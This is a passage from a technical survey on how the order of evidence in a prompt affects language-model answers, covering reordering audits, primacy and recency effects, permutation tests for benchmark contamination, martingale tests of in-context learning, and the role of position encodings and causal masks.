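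Order seems to matter most when the model has several plausible answers to choose from. When the two Gemini models had to pick one of five software tools and the request made the right choice clear, reordering flipped none of 200 cases. With ten tools and harder requests, it flipped more than half. Reordering worked examples before school mathematics problems flipped at most 0.5% of the Gemini models' answers, but for programming problems the rate was between 32% and 54%. A programming task has many acceptable solutions, and the order of the examples may affect which one a model writes.

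### How much is left after the control

The audit's same-order control covered only the two Gemini models at temperature 0. Paruchuri and colleagues reported results for eight of the control's twelve combinations of model and dataset. Two of the eight used the image questions that mention position, four used medical datasets, and two used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. In the two MMLU-Pro combinations, order accounted for an estimated 51% to 75% of the flip rate.

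| What the audit reordered | Model | Flips with order unchanged | Flips with order shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (MedFrameQA) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Images (MedFrameQA) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Evidence (MedXpertQA) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Evidence (MedXpertQA) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

Shuffling raised the flip rate in every row, but in three of the four rows the unshuffled rate was already more than half the shuffled rate. The differences are also uncertain. With 150 questions, roughly the size of these datasets, the 95% interval for a single Gemini-Pro flip rate was about ±8 percentage points. The difference between the shuffled and unshuffled rates should be more precise than that because both runs used the same questions, but the study gives no interval for it.

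For the other commercial models, the share of flips due to chance is unknown. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning services did not let users set the temperature, so the audit could not run them at 0. In a separate check, three identical calls gave differing answers in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for ChatGPT 5.5. That check used a different mix of questions, so its figures cannot be subtracted from the main results, but they suggest that chance could account for much of some models' flip rates.

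The same check provides some evidence that order matters. When Paruchuri and colleagues took the majority answer of three calls for each order, the flip rates of all six commercial models stayed within 4 points of the single-call figures. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, a majority of three departs less than 3% of the time, so voting should remove most occasional slips. But voting doesn't help when a model is evenly split between two answers to a question, and such questions may account for many of the flips.

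Order effects are harder to detect at higher temperatures. For answer options, the estimated excess in changed answers due to order in the Gemini models fell from about 5 points at temperature 0 to about 2 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The models may not have become less sensitive to order, because random variation changes more answers at those temperatures, including many that reordering would have changed anyway. A second measure, how much accuracy differs between orders after random variation is removed, fell much less.

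Another weakness of the control is that it repeats only the dataset's own order. If a model has seen that order in training, its answers may be unusually stable for that order, and the control would then underestimate chance variation in the shuffled prompts. Repeating several of the shuffled orders as well would show whether this happens.

### Fixing the prompt

Changes to the wording of the prompt helped in few cases. Paruchuri and colleagues had the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form and then answer from its rewrite. On the medical evidence questions, this cut Gemini-Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% but raised Gemini-Flash's from 26% to 30%. It made almost no difference to Gemini-Pro on two sets of text multiple-choice questions, where the flip rate was already 10% or less. It also left the higher flip rates on visual mathematics problems unchanged, at 29% for Gemini-Pro and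 35% for Gemini-Flash.

Even the drop from 30% to 18% calls for caution, because it comes from only 50 or 100 questions, and the same model's flip rate on the same dataset was 20% in the control experiment, with no fix applied. Adding a second technique, in which the model reconciled several passes over the evidence, brought the rate back up to 29%.

Gemini-Pro's flip rate on the hard medical evidence questions fell from 41% to 28% as its reasoning allowance grew from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, but it stayed near 11% on the easier MMLU-Pro questions. Adding a short disclaimer about order to the prompt raised the flip rate by an average of 2 percentage points across five models.

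A user can also ask twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagree. On text questions, this caught between 47% and 80% of the cases in which the answer would flip within six runs. The user still needs another way to answer the questions it catches. The section on the costs of order sensitivity covers a different kind of remedy, averaging predictions over orders.

### Does the first or the last item count for more?

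Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how much weight a model gives to evidence at different positions in the prompt, which a flip rate does not show. Each prompt contained a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain line of cancer cells, and ten experimental results. One result strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral padding. The supporting result appeared at position 1, 4, 7 or 10, with the padding always in the same order, and the model gave a probability that the hypothesis was true.

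The study compared the probability a model gave a hypothesis when the supporting result came first with the average over the three later positions. It measured the difference in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1 deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%. Over 768 hypotheses, four of the seven models gave the result more weight when it came first, a pattern known as primacy. The effect was 0.69 decibans for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered immediately and 0.20 when it reasoned first. It was largest, at 1.01, in a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to output a probability directly instead of writing it as text. That version also made the most accurate forecasts of the seven.

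Claude Opus 5 and another trained version of Qwen3, which reasoned before answering, leaned the other way by 0.27 decibans. The estimate for GPT-5.6-sol was −0.03 decibans, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.23. In the two pairs of models that differed only in whether they reasoned first, reasoning shifted the balance towards later positions by nearly half a deciban.

These effects are small, but they are averages of signed differences, in which random variation tends to cancel rather than add as it does in a flip rate. Real order effects can cancel too, if a model favours the first position on some hypotheses and later ones on others. The result for GPT-5.6-sol therefore shows little overall preference for the first position, which is a weaker property than order invariance.

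Other experiments have found recency, where later evidence counts for more. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems along with messages that proposed an answer, one from a software tool and one from the user. They tested both orders. If the sources are independent, the order should make no difference.

Kawada and Kellis describe the models' behaviour with a simple rule. Let L be the log-odds, using natural logarithms, of the proposed answer against the correct one before a message arrives. The message changes it to

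L′ = wL + s

where s is the strength of the message and w is the weight the model keeps on its earlier view. For a Bayesian, w is 1. In these models it was between 0.20 and 0.65. After two messages with strengths s₁ and s₂, the log-odds are

w²L + ws₁ + s₂

so the rule discounts the first message once and the second not at all. Reversing the messages changes the result by (1 − w) times the difference in their strengths, which is zero only if w is 1 or the messages are equally strong.

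For example, suppose L = −4, the tool's message has strength 3 and the user's has strength 1. A Bayesian ends at −4 + 3 + 1 = 0, or even odds, in both orders. A model with w = 0.5 ends at 2.5 if the tool's message comes last and at 1.5 if the user's does. If we count only the two competing answers, the proposed one has probability 0.92 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

The later message weighed more in the experiment, but by less than the rule predicts. For each unit of difference in strength, the two orders differed by 0.08 to 0.44 units of log-odds, compared with the 0.47 to 0.91 predicted from the models' responses to single messages.

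Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, tested order in a task with a clear benchmark. They revealed points on an unknown curve one at a time and asked language models to predict the rest. For comparison they used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating curves. Its prediction at a new location x is

k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

where y lists the observed values, K holds the assumed similarity between each pair of observed points, and k(x) holds the similarity between x and each observed point. Reordering the observations rearranges the entries of all three in the same way, and the rearrangements cancel. The Gaussian process therefore ends in the same state for the same set of points.

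The language models' confidence typically dipped and then recovered as points accumulated, and the dip came earlier when the most informative points came first. Lei and Cooper also inserted a point that contradicted the others. Predictions recovered less when the contradictory point came late than when it came midway, which they attribute to fewer supporting points following it. A method that uses only the set of points would make the same prediction whether the supporting points came before or after the contradictory one, so this result fits a model that gives recent points extra weight.

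Model family alone cannot explain the disagreement about direction. When Qwen3 models answered without reasoning, they favoured the first position in one of the first two studies and the later message in the other. The format of the evidence is a likelier explanation. Igoe and colleagues put ten similar results in a single list, while Kawada and Kellis used two messages from different sources. In conversation, a later message often corrects an earlier one, so a model trained on human text may have learned to give later messages more weight, even when the sources are independent.

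The tests also measure different things. When one strong result appears among neutral ones, no other evidence offsets it, so moving it shows how much weight the model gives each position. A test with two informative messages shows how much of the first message's effect remains after the second. Comparing the first position with the average of the rest can also hide a preference for both ends of a list. In one of the trained Qwen3 versions, the supporting result had as much effect in last place as in first. With only two messages, there is no middle to compare the ends with.

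A single list can also produce a recency effect, as in the coin-flip experiments of Gupta and colleagues, where every item was informative. Presenting the same evidence both as a list and as separate messages would show how much the format matters. The transformer's design, covered in its own section, may also favour certain positions.

### Using order to detect test questions in training data

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are published files of test questions. If a model's training data included the file, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used exchangeability to detect such contamination from the model's token probabilities, without access to its training data.

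Suppose the questions in a file are in random order. A model that was not trained on the file cannot predict which order its creators published. If a model assigns the published order a much higher probability than shuffled versions, it probably learned that order in training.

This argument holds even if the model is not order invariant. The model may assign much higher probability to some orders, such as those that put similar questions next to each other. If the published order is random and the model is independent of the file, that order is just another shuffle, so its rank among the others is equally likely to be any position from first to last.

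The basic test computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01 if the published order scores higher than all of them, and 0.08 if seven shuffles score higher than the published order. Under the null hypothesis that the model is independent of the file, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

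The p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence requires very many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which divides the file into consecutive blocks and shuffles the questions within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero. This version has no minimum p-value, but its guarantee is only approximate and assumes that the questions are i.i.d.

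To check the test, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and added ten test sets to the data, after shuffling each set to make it exchangeable. The block version of the test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. It missed the three that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

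Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread contamination. Apart from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which they considered borderline given the number of tests. Given the results with planted data, the many high p-values suggest that the models had not seen most of these files more than a few times, but they cannot rule out a single copy.

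A low p-value proves contamination only if the published order is random, and files often have some structure. Questions may carry serial numbers or be grouped by topic, and a model could then assign the published order a higher probability without having been trained on it. As a check, Oren and colleagues ran the test on BioMedLM, whose training data consisted only of biomedical papers and could not have included the benchmarks. They excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, on those files. The other 43 gave combined p-values of 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. They treat these results as suggestive, because selecting files this way removes the test's guarantee.

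Later results from the test need the same check. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of models in many languages, applied the test at a significance level of 0.001 and flagged every model except the base version of Gemma. One flagged dataset was XQUAD, which contains questions about short passages. If the file keeps questions about the same passage together, almost any model should assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The result for the base Gemma model counts somewhat against this explanation, since grouping should have affected that model too. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) counted p-values below 1/(1 + r) = 0.0013 as contamination. If r is the number of shuffles, the basic test can't give a p-value below that threshold, and only the block version could.

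The test also misses contamination that does not preserve the order of the file. A model might have learned from paraphrased questions, from the same questions in a different order, or from the benchmark's source material. A positive result also does not show how much contamination raised the model's score. Oren and colleagues recommend that creators of new benchmarks shuffle the questions before publication and announce that they have done so, which would make the exchangeability assumption true by design.

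## Letting the model continue the data: the martingale test

The forecaster from the first section gives red a probability of 0.5 on the first draw, 0.9 after a single red and 0.5 after a single blue. Shuffling a prompt would not reveal the problem with this forecaster. But suppose the forecaster makes up the first draw, choosing red with probability 0.5. The forecast of red for the second draw is then 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so the average forecast has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, although nobody has observed anything. Falck and colleagues based their test of language models on this idea.

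### The martingale property

The martingale property requires that, given the data so far, the next observation and the k-th next have the same distribution:

P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ)

for every n, every k and every possible value x. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. Here that quantity is the forecast.

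Every exchangeable sequence has this property, because swapping the observations at positions n + 1 and n + k leaves the joint probability unchanged. Summing the joint probabilities over all possible values of the other observations after position n therefore gives the same probability for x₁ to xₙ followed by x at position n + 1 as for x₁ to xₙ followed by x at position n + k. Dividing both by the probability of x₁ to xₙ gives the equation above.

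In the headache trial, the company has outcomes for fifty patients and wants to decide whether to stop early. It asks the model to generate outcomes for the other fifty, one at a time, and adds each one to the prompt before asking for the next. It repeats this many times. The forecast will rise in some of these simulated trials and fall in others, but it should not change on average.

The Beta-Bernoulli rule with a uniform prior meets this requirement. After thirty recoveries in fifty patients, its forecast for patient 51 is 31/52. If the invented patient 51 recovers, the forecast for patient 52 becomes 32/53, and otherwise it becomes 31/53. The average is

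31/52 × 32/53 + 21/52 × 31/53 = 31/52

An invented patient carries no information about the drug. If a model's forecast shifts on average, the model has in effect learned from its own guesses, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". The company would also get different forecasts for the same patient depending on whether it filled in that patient first or last.

### Passing the test without being order invariant

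The converse fails: a forecast can have the martingale property and still depend on order. Suppose a forecast for zeros and ones starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each new outcome. A forecast of q becomes (q + 1)/2 after a one and q/2 after a zero, so its average next value is

q × (q + 1)/2 + (1 − q) × q/2 = q

and it has the martingale property. But the three sequences with two ones and a zero are not equally probable.

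| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 × 1/4 × 5/8 | 5/64 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/8 | 3/64 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8 | 3/64 |

A shuffle test would detect that this forecast depends on order after only two outcomes, since the forecast is 5/8 after a zero and then a one, and 3/8 after a one and then a zero. Passing the martingale test therefore does not establish order invariance.

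The halfway forecast is a special case of an urn scheme that Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004) describe in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*. Unlike in Pólya's urn, the number of balls added can change from draw to draw. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains two balls of the drawn colour after the first draw, four after the second and eight after the third, its contents double each time. The new balls then make up half the urn, so the drawn colour's share moves halfway towards 1 and the other colour's share moves halfway towards 0.

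The halfway forecast lacks stationarity, which requires a stretch of given length to have the same distribution wherever it starts. Two ones in a row have probability 3/8 at the first two positions and 13/32 at the second and third. Berti and colleagues cite a theorem of Olav Kallenberg that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is stationary and has the martingale property. They also prove that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when the martingale property still holds after every reordering of finitely many positions.

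For zeros and ones, the shuffle test and the martingale test complement each other. If P(a, b) is the probability that the next two outcomes are a and then b, the first is a one with probability P(1, 0) + P(1, 1) and the second is a one with probability P(0, 1) + P(1, 1). The martingale property makes these sums equal, so P(1, 0) = P(0, 1), and the next two outcomes are equally likely in either order. Together with order invariance, this is Fortini and Petrone's condition for exchangeability. A model that satisfied both requirements at every point would therefore be exchangeable, though any real test can check only some of those points.

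Berti and colleagues also show that a sequence with the martingale property becomes exchangeable in the limit, as the number of past observations grows. Fortini and Petrone interpret such a sequence as evolving over time towards an exchangeable state. That state can be trivial, as it is with the halfway forecast. This forecast keeps jumping unless it is close to 0 or 1, so it eventually settles at one of them and the sequence ends in an unbroken run of zeros or ones. The run is exchangeable only because reordering identical values changes nothing.

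### The first tests, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Falck and colleagues tested six models that are now several generations old: Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used three kinds of artificial data:

- coin flips with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, written as ones and zeros;
- draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
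- patient records listing whether each person had a fever and a new disease, where the disease affected 30% of people without a fever and 70% of those with one.

The researchers told the models in the prompts that the observations were independent and identically distributed, which makes their order irrelevant. For coin flips and Gaussian draws, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations, and the model continued the list for half or twice that number. The researchers generated 200 continuations for each setting.

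They computed three statistics. A drift statistic subtracts the average of the second half of the continuations from the average of the first half. A correlation statistic multiplies each generated value by the difference between the next value and one further on, then averages the products. Under the martingale property, both have an expected value of zero. A spread statistic estimates the underlying rate from each continuation and takes the width of the range that contains the middle half of the estimates. This width should shrink at a known rate as the prompt includes more data.

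For comparison, Falck and colleagues generated continuations from a reference Bayesian model, which for coin flips was the Beta-Bernoulli rule with a uniform prior. They counted a drift or correlation result as a failure if it fell outside the range containing 95% of the reference model's results. The table gives the main findings for these two statistics.

| Data | Observed and generated values | Result |
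|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 and 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed at rates of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 50 and 100 | Failures became more frequent |
| Coin flips | 100 and 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards 1 |
| Gaussian, mean −1 | 100 and 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Fever and disease | 80 and 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

The models often passed the martingale test on short continuations when the Gaussian mean was 0. GPT-3.5 passed at a mean of −1, but its predictions were still not Bayesian, because its generated values had a variance of only 0.71 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.74). A Bayesian who knows that the data have variance 1 but is unsure of the mean should predict values with a variance above 1, whatever their prior.

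On the spread statistic, GPT-3 with 170 billion parameters and Mistral came closest to the reference. The estimates from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 converged too slowly as the prompt grew, and those from GPT-3.5 also varied too little when the prompt was short.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models trained to follow instructions. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the violations worse, but the models differed in other ways too. The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on coin-flip sequences and patient records with randomly chosen rates. The fine-tuned model came closer to the martingale property but still failed some of the checks.

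### How much the failures prove

Small errors have more chances to accumulate in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of going off course, for instance by starting to treat the list as a pattern to complete, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations because of this problem, which they raise in their paper, and they discarded continuations with unusual averages.

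Longer continuations also make the test more sensitive. By a rough calculation for a fair coin, the drift statistic from 200 continuations has a 95% range of about ±0.028 when each has 25 flips and ±0.014 when each has 100. Some models that passed the short test may therefore have had a drift that only the longer test could detect. Even allowing for both points, the steady drift towards 1 over a thousand flips would be a serious fault in a model used to simulate patients.

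The choice of reference model matters less for drift and correlation than for spread. Every exchangeable model has an expected drift of zero, so for these statistics the reference only determines how large a deviation counts as chance. That range can still mislead, because a model whose forecasts fluctuate widely, as the halfway forecast does, could have zero drift on average and still fall outside the range too often. For spread, a different prior can change the expected result itself. Falck and colleagues reply that a reasonable prior makes little difference once there are enough data. They add that an unreasonable prior could not easily explain GPT-3.5's results, because its small spread on short prompts would require a strong prior near the true rate, while its large spread on long prompts is evidence against such a prior.

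In the drift and correlation tests, Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed data before each continuation so that the results would not depend on one arrangement. This averages out any effect of the input order, so passing the tests is no evidence that a model ignores the order of its prompt. Failing them is still evidence against exchangeability.

The study concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but this conclusion depends on the definition of "Bayesian". Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, count a forecaster as Bayesian whatever rule it uses to predict the next observation from past ones. On this view, the models are Bayesian but lack a symmetry that the task requires, as does the matching predictor in the second section. A later section covers the reply by Chlon and colleagues, who measure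 how much the violations reduce predictive accuracy.

Artificial data let researchers compare the models with a known correct answer, but people rarely ask language models to continue lists of coin flips. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They calculated the probability of each option directly from the token probabilities instead of estimating it from samples. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B both violated the martingale property, mostly in the first few of a series of repeated answers (see the section on many answers within one context). Reducing the violations did not always make the probabilities more accurate. This is unsurprising, because a forecast that stays at 0.9 has the martingale property even if the event never happens. Both models are small, so the result doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

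### Uncertainty as missing data

A model with the martingale property would provide more than a stable forecast, because its continuations would show how uncertain it was about the underlying rate. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that statistical uncertainty comes from observations one does not have. If the company could observe every future patient, it would know the recovery rate exactly. Its uncertainty about the rate is therefore uncertainty about the missing patients, which it can simulate as follows:

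1. Draw the next observation from the predictive distribution and add it to the data.
2. Repeat this until the quantity of interest, such as the share of recoveries, has almost stopped changing, and record its value.
3. Return to the original data and start again.

The recorded values approximate what Fong and colleagues call the martingale posterior, which doesn't require the user to write down a prior. The martingale property ensures that the forecast converges in each run and that the average of its limits across runs equals the original forecast. If the forecasts come from an ordinary Bayesian model, the procedure reproduces that model's usual posterior, by a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949.

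Fong and colleagues demonstrated this with ten observations from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for the unknown mean that is centred on 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. In each of many runs, they generated a thousand further observations and updated their estimate of the mean after each one. The estimates started at 1.84 and settled at different values in different runs, and the distribution of these final values was very close to the posterior.

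In the headache trial, the same procedure separates the uncertainty that more data would remove (often called epistemic) from the uncertainty that would remain (aleatoric). Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule with a uniform prior, after thirty recoveries in fifty patients, the number of recoveries among the next fifty has a variance of about 23.2. About 11.8 of this comes from chance differences between patients and would remain even if the company knew the recovery rate. The other 11.4 comes from not knowing the rate and would shrink if the company studied more patients.

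A single forecast cannot show this split. Suppose three forecasters each give the next patient a 0.6 chance of recovery. The first is certain of the rate, so 60% of patients recover in every long continuation. The second follows the Beta-Bernoulli rule, so the share who recover varies moderately between continuations. The third uses the halfway rule, so 60% of continuations end with everyone recovering and 40% with nobody recovering. All three have the martingale property, but the third has an absurd martingale posterior for a drug trial. The property ensures that the procedure gives a definite answer, but how sensible that answer is depends on the forecasts.

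*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies the same reasoning to transformers. In its illustration, a model reads a patient's answers to part of a psychiatric questionnaire and generates the remaining answers. The variation between the generated questionnaires measures uncertainty about the patient's condition, not about the next answer. This is valid Bayesian inference if the model is exchangeable. Standard transformers are not exchangeable, so Ye and Namkoong trained small ones on artificial data using several methods that encourage exchangeability. They describe their contribution as conceptual rather than practical.

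A language model can satisfy the martingale property only approximately, and statisticians have begun to study how much that matters. In *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables*, Battiston and Cappello (2026) analyse sequences whose departures from the property are bounded by a sequence of numbers. They prove versions of the central limit theorem that hold when these bounds meet certain conditions. Statisticians can use these theorems to construct approximate credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. To apply them to a language model, one would have to show that its departures stay within such bounds, which looks difficult for a model that drifts steadily, as Llama 2 does.

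There is also direct evidence that language models keep poor track of how much data supports a forecast. Under a uniform prior, one head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give a forecast of 0.5, but another head should raise the first forecast to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure the weight of a model's belief. They gave nine open models (8 to 397 billion parameters) evidence about a coin, added new flips (usually sixteen), and compared the influence of the old evidence with that of the new.

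Sixty-four old flips should count for as much as sixty-four new ones. When the prompt listed the old flips one by one, they counted for as much as 20 to 53 new ones, depending on the model. When it gave only the totals, they counted for 9 to 151. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the old flips counted for 58 to 67 in either format.

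This experiment did not test the martingale property, and a forecaster could give evidence the wrong weight and still satisfy it. But that error would carry over to the martingale posterior. A Beta-Bernoulli forecaster that treated 64 flips as 20, with the same proportion of heads, would produce a posterior about 1.7 times as wide as it should be.

### Checking whether a model suits a task

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use generated data more practically, to predict whether a model can do a task from the examples in its prompt. They adapt the posterior predictive check, a standard way to criticise a Bayesian model. In this check, a statistician simulates data from the fitted model and looks at whether the real data are unusual in comparison.

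The usual check requires draws from the model's posterior, which a language model does not supply. Jesson and colleagues use continuations of the data instead. The user sets aside some real examples, and the model extends the remaining ones with examples of its own. Given this extended list, the model generates a new set of test examples. The user then measures how poorly the model predicts these test examples and the real ones set aside, using the average negative log-probability per token. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share in which the model predicted its own test examples no better than the real ones. A low value means that the model usually predicts the real data worse than its own output, a sign that it is unsuited to the task.

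They tried this with Llama 2 on four language tasks. The model did well at judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic, but little better than guessing at judging whether two medical questions meant the same thing and whether one sentence followed from another. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt, ten generated examples per continuation and 20 repetitions, the p-value separated the two pairs of tasks better than chance at every threshold tried, from 0.01 to 0.5.

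A simpler version of the test, which skips the continuations and compares the real examples with ones generated from the original prompt, was also useful. It raised fewer false alarms than the full version but missed more of the tasks that the model could not do. The full version with a threshold of 0.05 was generally more accurate. In an experiment with artificial numerical data, its p-value also tended to be lower when the model's predictions had larger errors, so it gave some sign of whether the prompt contained enough examples.

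Jesson and colleagues prove that their p-value equals the usual Bayesian one if the continuations are infinitely long and some other conditions hold. They assume that the model is exchangeable or closely approximates a distribution that is. The results of Falck and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, though less for continuations of ten examples than for long ones. The method can still be useful without a Bayesian interpretation if low p-values reliably identify tasks that a model does badly, but four language tasks are a small sample for judging that. One weakness would remain even if the model were exchangeable. If a task's labels are as random as coin tosses and the model correctly gives each a probability of one half, the real labels are as probable under the model as the ones it generates, so it can pass the check even though it can only guess.

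### Can the starting belief predict the change?

The term "martingale" also appears in research on whether reasoning entrenches a model's first opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's beliefs at the start and end of its reasoning. A Bayesian can expect new evidence to change their belief, but not in a particular direction, because they would already have adjusted for that. The starting belief should therefore not predict the change.

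To test this, He and colleagues collected beliefs on many questions and fitted the regression

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The score is the estimate of β₁. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. If the score is 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 0.8 has an expected change 0.05 higher than one that starts at 0.3.

The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to change their views, and the review records of a machine-learning conference. A separate judge model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. Positive scores were common across models, subjects and types of prompt. GPT-4o was among the models most prone to entrenchment, and forecasting was among the subjects where it was strongest. Step-by-step reasoning by a single model showed more entrenchment than some other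 formats. Where the correct answers were known, higher scores went with less accurate beliefs.

Falck and colleagues' test has the model generate further observations and checks the average forecast over many continuations of the same data. The Martingale Score instead compares beliefs across different questions, as the model adds arguments and outside evidence to its context. A model could fail either test and pass the other, and neither involves reordering.

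A positive score has more than one possible explanation. If a model starts out too cautious, giving 0.6 to claims that are usually true and 0.4 to claims that are usually false, good reasoning will push its beliefs apart and produce a positive score. But higher scores are linked to lower accuracy, which counts against this as the main explanation. Random errors in the judge's ratings of the starting belief are also an unlikely cause, because they lower the score. A starting rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by an apparent fall. A score of zero doesn't prove that the martingale property holds. If reasoning raised every belief by 0.1, the increase would appear in β₀ and the score would be zero, even though the change was predictable.

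## What in a transformer makes order matter

Attention, the main operation in a transformer, takes a weighted average of its inputs, and an average doesn't depend on their order. But "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" mean different things, so designers have to supply word order separately. Position encodings label each token with its place in the text, and a causal mask stops each token from using information from later ones. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that only these two components can make order matter, because all the others process a token the same way wherever it stands.

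### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In an attention layer, it computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's current vector. Token i then receives

Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

and d is the length of the key vectors. The weights α add up to one, and tokens whose keys match the query best get the largest weights. If the sums cover every token and no vector depends on position, shuffling the tokens only rearranges the terms of the sums. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, build their remedy for order sensitivity on this fact.

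Position encodings make a token's vectors depend on its position. GPT-2, for example, adds a position-specific vector to each token's embedding. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the attention weight between two tokens also depends on how far apart they are. The causal mask restricts the attention sum at position i to tokens at or before i.

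Either component is enough to break order invariance. Suppose a prompt contains three patient records, two recoveries and one failure, followed by a question about a fourth patient. If a recovery counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then with neither component and equal attention weights, the question's position receives the average, 2/3, whatever the order of the records.

Now suppose a position encoding makes the question weight the first, second and third records by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The result is 1/2 if the failure comes last and 5/6 if it comes first.

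To see the effect of the mask, suppose a transformer has no position encoding and two layers that use equal attention weights. In the first layer, the first record can use only itself, the second averages the first two, and the third averages all three. If recovery is coded as 1 and failure as 0, the order recovery, recovery, failure gives the vectors 1, 1 and 2/3. In the second layer, the question averages these three vectors and gets 8/9.

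| Order of the records | Neither component | Position encoding only | Causal mask only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, recovery, failure | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Recovery, failure, recovery | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Failure, recovery, recovery | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

With a single layer, the mask would have no effect here, because the question comes last and can use every record equally. The second layer makes order matter because each record's vector now also reflects the records before it. The first record contributes three times, once directly and twice through the others, so its total weight is 11/18, against 5/18 for the second and 2/18 for the third.

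In this example the mask favours early records and the encoding favours late ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B. They gave it twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared normal runs with runs in which the model processed each document without information from the others. The causal mask generally favoured documents far from the question, while the rotary encoding favoured those near it. These opposing tendencies could help explain why the first item counts for more in some shuffling experiments and the last item counts for more in others.

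### Position information from the mask alone

A transformer with a causal mask can work out token positions without being given them. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the first layer of such a network can recover each token's absolute position. Suppose the text opens with a marker whose value is 1, all other tokens have a value of 0, and each token gives equal weight to itself and all earlier tokens. The token at position t then receives 1/t, from which the rest of the layer can calculate t.

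The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reviews separate evidence on trained networks. Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that causal transformers can model language well without position encodings, and could read position information from the networks' internal vectors. Chi and colleagues found that the variance of these vectors is smaller at later positions even before training.

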